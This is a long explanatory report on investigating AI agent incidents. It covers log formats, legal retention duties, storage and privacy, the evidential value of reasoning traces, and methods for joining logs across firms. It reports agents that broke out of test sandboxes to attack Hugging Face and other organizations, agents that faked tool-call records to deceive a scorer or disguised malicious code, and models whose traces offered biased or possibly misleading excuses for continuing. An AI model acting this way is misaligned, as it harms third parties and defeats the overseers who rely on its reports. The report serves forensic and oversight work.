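Ezell and colleagues ask for each component's logs because a fault may lie outside the model. A coding agent may fail to fix a bug because the harness didn't pass it all the error messages, and the model's own log would show only a poor repair. They also want a record of how the agent gained access to a tool, and of the tool's state (such as the contents of a shopping cart) before, during and after its use. A log of browser snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

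OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of fields in a log, so that one company's software can read another's records. The basic unit is a span, which records one operation with its start and end. In *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, one span represents a single call to a model, and its name combines the type of operation with the name of the model requested. Other conventions cover agent spans, which record calls that create or run an agent.

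The conventions have grown quickly. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and 1.39 covered the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. Version 1.40 added a span for retrieving documents, and 1.41 required the name of each tool span to include the tool's name.

OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, according to its *Generative AI semantic conventions* page. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) reports that, as of 21 August, the repository still marked the conventions as "Development" and had no official release, so field names can still change. Version 1.37 had already renamed the field for the model's provider, and an investigator whose logs span that change has to search for both names.

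The two proposals differ most over how much content to record. Ezell and colleagues want complete inputs and outputs saved by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the list of tools available to the model an opt-in field. An older version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed software to capture prompts and replies but required a way to turn the capture off, citing privacy and the amount of data. A company could follow those rules and record the time and model of every call without saving any of the text the model received.

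An operator can use OpenTelemetry's format to record the content that Ezell and colleagues ask for. The format also helps record the link between a parent agent and its children, which their table of required information does not list separately. Wang and colleagues' survey describes how systems based on OpenTelemetry connect workflows, agents, models and tools through parent and child spans.

Wang and colleagues warn that records with the same structure may not be equivalent. For example, one firm might fill its result field with raw output and another with a version its harness had shortened, and an investigator could easily treat the two as comparable.

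### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

Gruber and Hilgert's study of OpenClaw, a popular agent, shows what records an operator gets without adding any logging. They installed a February 2026 version on a Debian Linux virtual machine and read the source code to learn where the program stores data. They then carried out one action at a time and saved an image of the disk after each. They compared consecutive images to see which files each action had created, changed or deleted, and checked the files' contents against what they had typed.

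Almost everything was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. It held the settings and older copies of them, the agent's credentials, descriptions of its role and user, daily notes, uploaded files and transcripts. Other files listed scheduled jobs and subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task. The runtime logs were in a separate temporary folder.

From these files Gruber and Hilgert could recover a good deal:

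- *Requests*: the user's messages and uploaded files. Messages sent through Telegram also carried the sender's name, account number and time.
- *Actions*: the tool calls in the transcripts, and a history of jobs that ran on a schedule with no request just before them.
- *Delegation*: the task given to each subagent. The subagent's transcript labels that task as a user message, so an investigator who missed the link could blame the user for the agent's own instruction.
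- *Deleted sessions*: when a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript and removes it from an index, but leaves the contents on disk.
- *Earlier settings*: backup copies with dates, which show roughly what configuration applied at a given time.

They could also reconstruct some earlier versions of the agent's notes, because the transcript contained the text of any note the agent had read or edited with its tools. This method misses any change the user made directly in the file.

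The largest gap in the records was the context. OpenClaw sometimes keeps a summary of which files it added to the context, but the summary may describe only the latest state and never contains the full tool descriptions that the model received. The best list of tools available in a run was in the runtime logs, which are kept for 24 hours. After that, an investigator can still see which tools the agent used but may not be able to establish which others it could have used. By default, OpenClaw may clear entries in the register of subagents even sooner, an hour after creating them.

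The reasoning traces in the files varied by model developer. For Claude and Gemini, the files held summaries and encrypted data instead of the full text. The transcript may also contain reasoning and tool details that OpenClaw did not show the user, so investigators have to separate what it contains from what the user saw when they ask what the user knew.

Gruber and Hilgert tested only one operating system and did not examine the computer's memory, its network traffic, or how long the files survive in ordinary use. Still, OpenClaw's records are richer than those of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for groups of agents. In an earlier study, which Gruber and Hilgert review, Walker and colleagues recovered no structured records of AutoGen's tool calls, partly because the framework's developers had phased out runtime logging.

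### Agent logs recovered from an attacker

The same files can help investigators when the person running the agent is an attacker who does not intend to cooperate. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a 2026 case. The owner of a server discovered that an intruder was using it to attack other companies, and downloaded the intruder's working folder before cleaning the machine.

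The intruder ran two coding agents on the server, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so their session logs were there too. OALABS, a security research group, collected more than 1,000 sessions, which included the attacker's prompts, the tools used, the models' reasoning text and the few policy violations the models had flagged. Other files documented breaches of at least 14 companies. There was so much material that the researchers had Claude write a program to sort it.

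File dates showed that someone had been using this copy of Claude for months before the intrusion. When OALABS put the sessions in order, it found that the earlier ones came from a software developer who had been building websites, not the attacker. The attacker had compromised the developer's machine on 2 February and copied the whole Claude server to a new machine on 16 February. Anyone who treated the folder as one person's work would have dated the attacks months too early or suspected the developer. A field identifying who started each run would have made the two users' sessions much easier to separate, unless the attacker had been using the developer's identity.

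Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that, according to the researchers, the logs survived because the attacker made the mistake of running the agents on someone else's server. If the attacker had used a machine that nobody else could reach, investigators would probably have had to ask Anthropic and OpenAI for whatever records the companies still held.

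Such mistakes are common enough to support larger studies. Cisco's security research group, Talos, has collected prompt logs that Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on the machines that run them. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers had accidentally exposed these logs online. A collection made this way over-represents careless attackers and cannot show how often competent ones use agents.

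A prompt log also provides limited evidence of who was involved. Gambit Security, another research firm, investigated the use of Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to steal records from nine Mexican government agencies. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* describes a lone hacker, while Live Science describes a small group. The prompts alone would not show which description is correct, because several people can type into one session.

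### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act sets the clearest duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI used in certain sensitive areas and AI built into some regulated products. The Act's *Article 12* requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must make a system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. Developers are largely free to choose which fields to record, and could comply without saving the full context of every model call.

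Article 19, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers (the companies that supply the systems) to keep the logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers (the organizations that use the systems). Deployers have to keep only the logs under their control, so this article would not require firm A to obtain firm B's network records.

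None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the whole group of rules that contains the three articles, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Cooley reports that the law was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Even then, an agent that updates price lists would probably fall outside the high-risk class.

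US federal agencies received stricter instructions much earlier. In August 2021, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-21-31 required them to keep most types of log for 12 months in active storage, where staff can search them at once, and then for another 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper and slower. The memorandum predates today's AI agents and concerns ordinary system, network and cloud logs, but those are still the records that would show an agent's effects on an agency's systems.

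### Default periods and how long is long enough

AI companies' default retention periods are shorter. In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. The 30-day default matches that of OpenAI's API. Like OpenAI, Anthropic offered zero-retention agreements to approved customers.

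A 30-day retention period would have been too short in July 2026. OpenAI dates its agents' first misuse of Artifactory to 20 April, and it matched the credentials with Hugging Face 91 days later, on 20 July. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, it would have lost those showing how the agents began exchanging messages in May and how they first reached the internet. The Mexican intrusions lasted two and a half months, according to Live Science, so 30 days of records would have covered less than half of them on the final day. A six-month retention period would have covered both cases.

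Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation begins. They also recommend keeping logs longer for agents that make purchases, help with financial decisions or handle dangerous information, even if nobody has reported a problem. The second recommendation is sensible, but it relies on the operator recognizing risky work in advance. OpenAI's agents were taking a test in sandboxes with no direct internet access, and an operator could easily have kept logs of such runs only for the default period.

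### What storage costs

METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts. If each contained 5 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and each token took 4 bytes, the transcripts would total 1,300 × 5,000,000 × 4 = 26 billion bytes, or 26 GB. Storing them in the cloud would cost about 60 US cents a month, assuming a price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month.

Saving the full context for every model call takes more space, because each call sends most of the earlier text again. If a run made 1,000 calls with an average context of 200,000 tokens, its contexts would total 200 million tokens, or 800 MB, which is 40 times the size of the 20 MB transcript. Storing the contexts for 1,300 such runs would take about 1 TB and cost $24 a month. An operator can avoid most of this storage by saving each piece of text once and listing hashes, as in firm A's record.

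Even the more than seven billion logs that OpenAI cited would take about 7 TB if they averaged 1,000 bytes each, or roughly $160 a month at the same price. Searchable storage costs more than an archive, which is one reason to divide the retention period between the two, as M-21-31 does. The memorandum asked agencies to keep full copies of network traffic, which are much larger than logs, for only 72 hours. However, cost is a poor reason to delete transcripts within six months.

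### Privacy, zero retention and stored secrets

Privacy is a better reason to limit how long records are kept. A transcript can contain everything a user typed, along with emails and documents from people who never agreed to deal with an AI agent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. In many circumstances, people can also ask an organization to delete their data. The regulation recognizes network security as a legitimate reason to process data, but that would not justify keeping every transcript forever in case it proved useful. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act both allow data protection law to override their six-month minimum.

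Zero-retention agreements limit what the developer stores, but the operator can still save its own transcripts. Investigators lose the developer's copy, which they could otherwise compare with the operator's. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases, and suggest that strict conditions for these agreements could at least reduce misuse. But the customers with the strongest case for zero retention, such as hospitals and law firms, may also run the agents whose mistakes do the most harm. For these customers, a developer could perhaps keep only the time and a hash of each request and reply. The hash would not reveal a long text, but an investigator could use it to confirm that the operator's copy was the original.

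Saved records can also help a future attacker. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) examined what four coding tools leave on a computer, including Codex, Claude Code and Cursor. Their login files may contain tokens that give access to the user's account, and configuration files may contain API keys and cloud credentials. An agent that opens such a file can copy the contents into its transcript. In the OALABS case, the attacker who copied the developer's Claude server also got months of the developer's session logs.

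Redaction deals with part of this risk. Before writing a record, the harness can replace each key or token it finds with a fingerprint that investigators can still match. Software recognizes keys with a standard format fairly easily, but it can miss a password in the middle of a sentence. Redacting personal information is harder to reconcile with an investigation because, in a case like EchoLeak, the private email is also the evidence. Ezell and colleagues therefore redact the incident report and keep the complete log for investigators.

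Encryption can protect that complete log. With public-key encryption, the harness encrypts each record with one key, and only a second key, stored elsewhere, can decrypt it. An intruder who takes over the harness can read new records as the harness writes them, but not older ones. If the operator uses a different key for each customer, it can also meet a customer's deletion request by destroying that customer's key, which makes every copy of their records unreadable, including those in backups.

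The operator itself might still browse the records. To guard against this, it can divide the unlocking key among several holders with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To require any two of three holders, the operator treats the key as a number *k*, picks a second number *a* at random, and gives the holders *f(1)*, *f(2)* and *f(3)*, where *f(x) = k + ax*. The first two can recover the key by computing *2f(1) − f(2)*, and the other pairs have similar formulas. In practice the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one holder's share gives no information about *k*.

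Firm A could give one share to its security team, one to its lawyers and one to an outside trustee. The security team could then open the logs only with the agreement of one of the other two. Getting that agreement could slow the response to an attack, so firm A might leave the last few days of records readable by its responders and lock everything older.

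## What reasoning traces can and cannot prove

METR and Hugging Face reached different conclusions about the agents' motives, partly because METR had the agents' reasoning traces. Investigators can use traces to answer questions about motive that they can't answer from other logs, but a model may misread its situation, or omit the deciding reason for its action, and still write a fluent explanation. In many cases the operator cannot read the trace at all.

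### Who can read the reasoning

AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) states that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to operators, while the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the original. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no display setting now returns the raw text. Anthropic's newer models omit even the summary unless the operator requests it.

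OpenAI similarly withholds the raw reasoning of the models it hosts and provides summaries only on request. For its downloadable gpt-oss models, however, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises companies that serve them to return the raw reasoning by default. OpenClaw's files also lacked the full text of the reasoning from Google's Gemini.

| Form | Where an operator gets it | Who can read the full reasoning |
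|---|---|---|
| Raw text | gpt-oss; formerly Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Whoever runs the model |
| Summary | Claude and OpenAI's hosted models, on request; by default on some older Claude models | Only the developer |
| Encrypted block | Claude; OpenAI's hosted models when OpenAI does not store the responses | Only the developer, although the operator can keep the block |
| No readable text | The default on newer Claude models and OpenAI's hosted models | Only the developer, if the model reasoned at all |

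An investigator who finds no readable reasoning should check whether the model wrote any. With Claude, an empty field beside a long encrypted signature means the model reasoned and Anthropic withheld the text. If there is no reasoning block, the model may not have reasoned, or the harness may have discarded the block. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens each reply used, so the operator can at least see how much reasoning the model wrote.

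Operators may not discover that the reasoning text is missing until they need it. McCanna, who writes a personal blog, opened Claude Code's saved session logs and found a 600-character signature with no reasoning beside it. McCanna warns against promising anyone an audit trail based on such logs. The encrypted blocks are still worth saving because Anthropic holds the key and could in principle decrypt an operator's copy after deleting its own.

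Summaries of reasoning are imperfect evidence because a different model writes them. Anthropic says they preserve the key ideas, but they could omit a one-line doubt that the agent then dismissed, which may be what an investigator is looking for. Some Claude models also write progress updates for the person watching. When an operator requests summaries, these updates arrive in the same kind of block as the reasoning. Nothing distinguishes the two, so an investigator could mistake a note to the user for the agent's private reasoning.

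### What traces added to the July investigation

The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR included the raw reasoning, although OpenAI limited how much of it METR could publish. To find out why agents had joined the attack, METR used AI agents to label the traces of 100 that joined in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
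|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labels put the scorer first for about 60 agents and solutions or other runs first for about 30. METR did not have time to check the labels closely and found the two motives hard to separate. Still, the table suggests that Hugging Face's explanation, that the intruder wanted the test's solutions, was more incomplete than wrong. Most agents showed some interest in solutions or earlier runs, but nothing in the logs indicated why they also wanted the scorer.

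The traces also showed that agents recognized the attack as out of scope. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR examined samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. A network log could show that the agents had broken the rules, but not that they had recognized this beforehand.

Some of the most useful passages concern things that agents decided not to do. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and suggested it to the others. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering. Mail server logs would not show this exchange because no email was sent. METR also searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking. It found between three and six, none of which did so.

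Some evidence suggests that these traces were candid. Many agents aimed to alter the record of their tool calls to deceive the scorer, but METR saw no similar aim to alter their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on the contents of their traces.

### Why Anthropic withdrew a claim about what Claude believed

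Investigators can go wrong if they assume that a reasoning trace is accurate, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows. It was published on 30 July and disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security exercises in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

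In July Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence was that Claude kept calling the internet simulated in its reasoning traces. Anthropic withdrew this claim in a longer assessment in September, accepting that it should not have drawn such a strong conclusion "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. At action 81 of the run, the model wrote that a check on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet." In its next trace, it noted that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable. It then concluded with fair confidence that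 the internet was simulated, and carried on.

To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognized the evidence of a real system, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, by itself, to separate copies of the model and asked them whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original traces, the model had clearly judged only 1% that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

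Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model read the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Part of the gap may instead be due to a false statement at the start of the original run, not shown to the copies, that there was no internet access. But that statement was there throughout, and the model's answers still changed as the run went on. When Anthropic paused the run shortly after the model had settled on the upload and asked about real-world effects, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that there might be some. By action 250 only about 15% did, although evidence that the internet access was real had kept accumulating.

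### Did the stated reasons drive the actions?

A trace can be wrong about the evidence and still contain the true reason for an action. If a stated belief drives an action, changing the belief should change the action. Anthropic tested for this by editing the transcripts, rerunning the models from chosen points and checking whether their behaviour changed.

Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation had some effect on its actions, but it explains much less than the reasoning trace suggests. In reruns, Anthropic added signs that the system was real just before the model committed to the upload. With these signs, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, much as before. It stopped using the original route only when told explicitly that the machine was on the public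 internet, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

The traces of Claude Opus 4.7 were a better guide. The model attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the exercise's fictional target. It wrote that the company was real and assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Adding a record of the company's long history made almost no difference to how often the model acted against the company in reruns (67%, compared with 69% before). A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly just reading, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. As the trace suggested, the model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. But it had hardly examined its assumption that it did, and when Anthropic asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

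In the third case, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped after recognizing the company's name. Anthropic reran the model from that point with a sentence inserted into its reasoning. The model stopped in every rerun where the sentence stated that the situation was real, and in none where it stated that the internet was simulated. Traces are therefore worth reading, because what a model writes in its trace can affect what it does next.

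The same case shows that a single trace is weak evidence of how a model generally behaves. The original transcript accurately records the model recognizing a real company and stopping, but in reruns without the inserted sentence, the model backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. An investigator who expected it to stop again would usually have been wrong.

Anthropic also found an influence that investigators would be unlikely to see in a trace. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already been doing so in its previous turns.

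These experiments are limited because the edited runs still contained the model's earlier harmful actions, another Claude model supplied some of the tool results, and AI graders classified most of the answers. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

### Incomplete, mistaken and misleading traces

A trace is incomplete if it leaves out something that influenced the action. Anthropic cites evaluations of Mythos 5 and research by Betley and colleagues (2026) as evidence that models do not always write down everything they are thinking. The effect of the reminders may be an example. An investigator therefore cannot conclude that the agent overlooked a risk just because the trace does not mention it.

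A mistaken trace gives a false account that the model appears to accept, so it can be good evidence of what the agent believed even though it is poor evidence of what happened. The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether its internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It had some grounds for this, such as implausibly fast replies. When Anthropic later suggested that the model had weighed the evidence unfairly, it at least partly agreed in every answer.

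A model writes a misleading trace in order to give its reader a false impression. This is the hardest kind to prove, and Anthropic did not establish it for Mythos 5, although several results raised the suspicion:

- *Private answers*: the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise.
- *Contradictions*: when it admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retreated to certainty that everything was simulated in 56% of cases. It stopped or limited its actions in 7%.
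- *Internal signals*: Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output indicated that they were real.

This evidence is not decisive, because the translation tool can produce made-up content and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The contradictory answers show only that at least one in each pair was not an honest report. The trace may have been mistaken, misleading or a mixture of both, and the distinction may not be sharp for a language model. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

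Misleading text is easier to identify when an agent addresses it to someone else. In the July intrusion, one agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics. An investigator can compare that description with the code, but can't check a private trace so directly. METR searched traces and found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from humans, but such a search cannot find a deception the agent never wrote down.

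### Best evidence of intent, or a statement to corroborate

One view is that traces are the best available evidence of intent. The agent writes them before it knows how the action will turn out. They record alternatives it rejected, and in the July intrusion they distinguished between motives that would have produced the same network traffic. The other methods have problems too. Answers to later questions depend on how the questions are worded, edited reruns cannot fully reproduce the original conditions, and tools for reading a model's internal activity are still unreliable. Even after withdrawing its July claim, Anthropic says it trusts traces and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

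The opposing view is that a trace is a statement by the party under investigation, so investigators should corroborate it like any other statement. Mythos 5 gave the same excuse throughout a run of nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic's investigators believed it for several weeks, and one of the company's automated monitors would also have accepted it. On this view, a trace's fluency and detail are dangerous because they make an unsupported explanation sound complete.

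The second view is the safer basis for an investigation, but some traces are still stronger evidence than others, depending largely on whether the statement helped the agent to continue. Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated removed an obstacle to finishing its task. An agent that wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope was stating a reason to stop, which is harder to dismiss as an excuse and is fairly strong evidence that the agent had recognized the limit. It does not show how much the limit mattered to the agent, and METR found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did.

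### A rule for using traces

Suppose that firm A's agent had looked in firm D's folder before uploading the new price list, and had written that it would replace the old one. How much investigators could conclude would depend on what else they had:

| Evidence | What it supports | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The trace alone | The agent wrote this before acting, so the consideration had come up | The agent described replacing the old list |
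| The trace and matching tool calls | The agent had the information it described and tried to do what it wrote | One call returned the old file's name, and the next uploaded a file with that name |
| The trace, the tool calls and the affected organization's log | The action took place and had the described effect | Firm D's storage log shows the upload replacing the old file at that time |

If firm A had only a summary of the trace, the first row would support even less, because another model would have written the words. The second row depends on the tool-call records being genuine, and in the July investigation some transcripts contained records that were not.

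Even all three together would not prove that the agent's written reason was its real one. Firm A could test a stated reason by making edits and rerunning the agent, as Anthropic did.

The end of the July intrusion shows why the affected organization's records matter. On 13 July, one agent lost access to a service it was using, guessed from the error that the service was overloaded, and decided to wait. The trace and the error message establish that access had failed, but the agent's explanation was probably wrong. Hugging Face was shutting the agents out that day and had contacted Modal to close their base there. An investigator with only that agent's transcript might have recorded an outage.

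## Joining separate logs into one timeline

The agent's transcript of 13 July and Hugging Face's records of shutting the agents out may well describe the same event, but neither refers to the other. Connecting them requires log correlation, which means matching entries in different logs that record the same event or linked events. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack may pass through several agents, searches and tool calls before anyone can see its purpose. Someone who reads the log entries one at a time can miss how they connect.

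### The procedure

Investigators can join logs in five steps:

1. *Convert the logs to one format.* Each entry gets a time in UTC, the name of its log, the account, the action, the target and the outcome. Investigators keep the original line too, because conversion loses detail. They also note what each time refers to, since one server may log the moment a request arrives and another the moment it finishes answering.
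2. *Correct the clocks.* They estimate how far each machine's clock was from a chosen reference clock, and how uncertain the estimate is.
3. *Match events.* They look for entries that record one event from two sides, such as a request leaving firm A and arriving at firm C.
4. *Order events.* They use the corrected times where these are far enough apart, and cause and effect where they are not.
5. *Grade each link.* They mark every connection as certain, probable or guessed.

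| Grade | What the investigator has | In the four-firm example |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Both logs contain a value that only this event could have produced | Firms A and C logged the same trace number and parent number for the request |
| Probable | Several details agree, but another event could share them | Firm D's log shows firm A's account and firm B's address at about the right time |
| Guessed | The order of events is suggestive, but the entries share no detail | An employee of firm D restored an old file an hour later, perhaps because of the upload |

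Even a link graded "certain" is reliable only if the logs are genuine. Investigators grade each link separately because errors accumulate. If an account depends on four links, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole account has a 66% chance of being right (0.9^4).

### Trace identifiers

The best basis for a match is usually a trace identifier, a number that travels with a request so that every system it touches can log the same number. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the consortium that sets web standards, defines a common format. The sender adds a header to the request, such as this sample from the standard:

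```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The 32 characters after the version number, `00`, represent a 16-byte trace number. Every request that stems from the same original operation carries this number. The next 16 characters represent an 8-byte parent number, which identifies the sender's own request. The final `01` means that the sender may have recorded the request. A 16-byte number has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so two systems that choose at random will almost never choose the same one.

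Firm A's harness could create a trace number when the price-list run starts and send it with the request for exchange rates, along with a parent number that identifies the tool call. Firm C would log both numbers. If firm C's server then queried a database, it would pass on the trace number but replace the parent number with one for its own query. Investigators could later follow the parent numbers back from the database query to the agent's tool call. The harness would need to use one trace number for the whole run, because separate numbers for each tool call would leave the calls unconnected.

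Agent software often has its own identifiers. In OpenClaw, Gruber and Hilgert found one identifier for each long-lived session and another for each run within it. These help an investigator sort the operator's files, but another firm can log them only if the harness sends them.

### Why trace numbers get lost between firms

In the example, the agent uploads the price list with a script it wrote. Unless the script adds the header, firm D receives no trace number. Under the standard, firm D's tracing software then creates a new number, unconnected to firm A's.

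A firm may also discard the number deliberately. W3C allows a service to restart a trace so that outsiders cannot link its requests to one another, although it considers the privacy risk theoretical and says restarts should be kept to a minimum. A draft from the IETF (2024), which develops internet standards, warns that unauthorized people could use the headers to infer a map of a network. A firm that restarts traces can preserve the link privately by logging the incoming number beside its new one.

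It could also return the new number to the caller. The 2021 standard covers only requests, but W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) lists an update that would also carry trace information in responses. In August 2025 the update was still a candidate for adoption.

A company may receive a trace number and still keep no record of it, because many companies save only a sample of their traces to limit costs. The sender can flag a request to recommend that the receiver record it, but each company decides for itself. If three companies each kept one request in 100 and chose independently, all three would have a record of only one request in a million.

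Work that waits in a queue causes another kind of gap. If firm D's server accepts the upload and a separate job processes the file that night, the job does not receive the original header. Dash0, which sells monitoring software, calls queues and background jobs the hardest case, because the trace information has to travel with the work.

Two entries can also share a trace number without belonging to the same request, because a sender can put any number in the header. W3C warns that a malicious caller could forge colliding trace numbers and make monitoring data unusable. An agent that writes its own requests could also reuse an old number by accident, for example by copying a header from a log. Investigators should check that the entries' times and contents also agree.

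### Matching without a shared number

When no trace number survives, investigators look for other details that appear in both logs. Each can produce false matches.

A credential shows which account a request used, but many agents may share that account. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential, and any agent on the message board could have used the 14 Hugging Face credentials that one agent posted there on 10 July. Searching by credential can also return unrelated events. A search for OpenAI agents' use of exposed credentials would find both the July intrusion and an event on 26 May, when agents in a different research workload used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that the two were connected.

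The source address in a log belongs to the last machine that forwarded the request. When OpenAI's agents relayed requests through a public service that takes screenshots of websites, the receiving server would have logged that service's address, which its other users share.

File hashes are more specific, because two different files will almost never have the same hash. But agents in July copied tools from the message board, so finding one tool's hash in two places would not show that the same agent had been in both. Comparing hashes can also miss a real connection. One agent encrypted a 16 MB archive and split it into five parts before uploading it, so none of the parts would have had the original's hash.

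Unusual strings, such as odd filenames or invented names, are easy to search for but also easy to misread. METR first thought that PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing on the message board, meant a phase of one of the agents' projects. On its third visit to OpenAI, it learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name. Two agents used the name, with different endings, because both had named themselves after the same task. A string also appears in the transcript of every agent that reads it. To find a message's author, an investigator has to look for the text in the arguments of the tool call that posted it, because text in a tool result shows only that the agent read it.

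Request timing is the weakest detail for matching log entries on a busy server. Suppose an investigator can place firm A's request only within a 0.3-second window. If firm C receives 20 requests for exchange rates per second, the investigator should expect about six unrelated requests in that window (20 × 0.3). If firm C receives one such request per minute, the expected number is 0.005, and timing alone is fairly good evidence of a match.

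Combining details helps only if they are independent. Suppose one in 100 of firm D's requests comes from firm B's address and one in 200 uses firm A's account. If the two were unrelated, one request in 20,000 would have both. But if firm A always works through firm B, every request from firm A's account comes from firm B's address, so the address adds no evidence. In the match of 20 July, the hostname of OpenAI's server added more than another shared credential would have.

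### Correcting the clocks

Firms A and C both logged the request for exchange rates. The times below are in seconds, counted from the moment that firm A's log shows the request leaving:

| Event | Firm A's clock | Firm C's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A sends the request | 0.000 | |
| Firm C receives it | | 3.150 |
| Firm C sends the reply | | 3.250 |
| Firm A receives the reply | 0.400 | |

Taken literally, these times would mean that firm A had its answer almost three seconds before firm C received the question. Firm C's clock must be ahead, and the four times limit how far. The request cannot have arrived before it left, so firm C's clock is at most 3.150 − 0.000 = 3.150 seconds ahead. The reply cannot have arrived before it left either, so the clock is at least 3.250 − 0.400 = 2.850 seconds ahead. The best estimate is the midpoint:

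((3.150 − 0.000) + (3.250 − 0.400)) / 2 = 3.000 seconds

The midpoint is exactly right if the request and the reply took equally long to cross the network. Together they took 0.300 seconds, which is the 0.400 seconds firm A waited minus the 0.100 seconds firm C took to answer. If nearly all of that 0.300 seconds was in one direction, the estimate could be off by up to half of it, or 0.150 seconds.

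Investigators can now subtract 3.000 seconds from every time in firm C's log, but they cannot use the result to order events less than 0.150 seconds apart. Suppose firm A logged an event at 0.300 and firm C logged one at 3.230, which becomes 0.230 after correction. Firm C's event appears to come first, but the gap of 0.070 seconds is too small to be sure.

Further exchanges can narrow the range. If another request showed that firm C's clock was between 2.950 and 3.250 seconds ahead, the two ranges would overlap only between 2.950 and 3.150, so the estimate would become 3.050 seconds with an uncertainty of 0.100. The exchanges need to be close together in time because the offset can change. A clock that runs fast by ten parts per million gains almost 0.9 seconds a day, and a machine may also reset its clock during an incident.

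Firm D's log gives a much poorer estimate because it drops fractions of a second. It shows the upload at 08:14:11, so its clock read between 11 and 12 seconds past the minute. According to firm A's record, the script ran from 08:14:07.312 to 08:14:09.847. Firm D's clock was therefore between about 1.2 and 4.7 seconds ahead of firm A's, or 2.9 seconds ahead, plus or minus 1.8. To compare an event at firm C with one at firm D, investigators have to add the two uncertainties, which total more than 1.9 seconds.

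### Ordering events by cause

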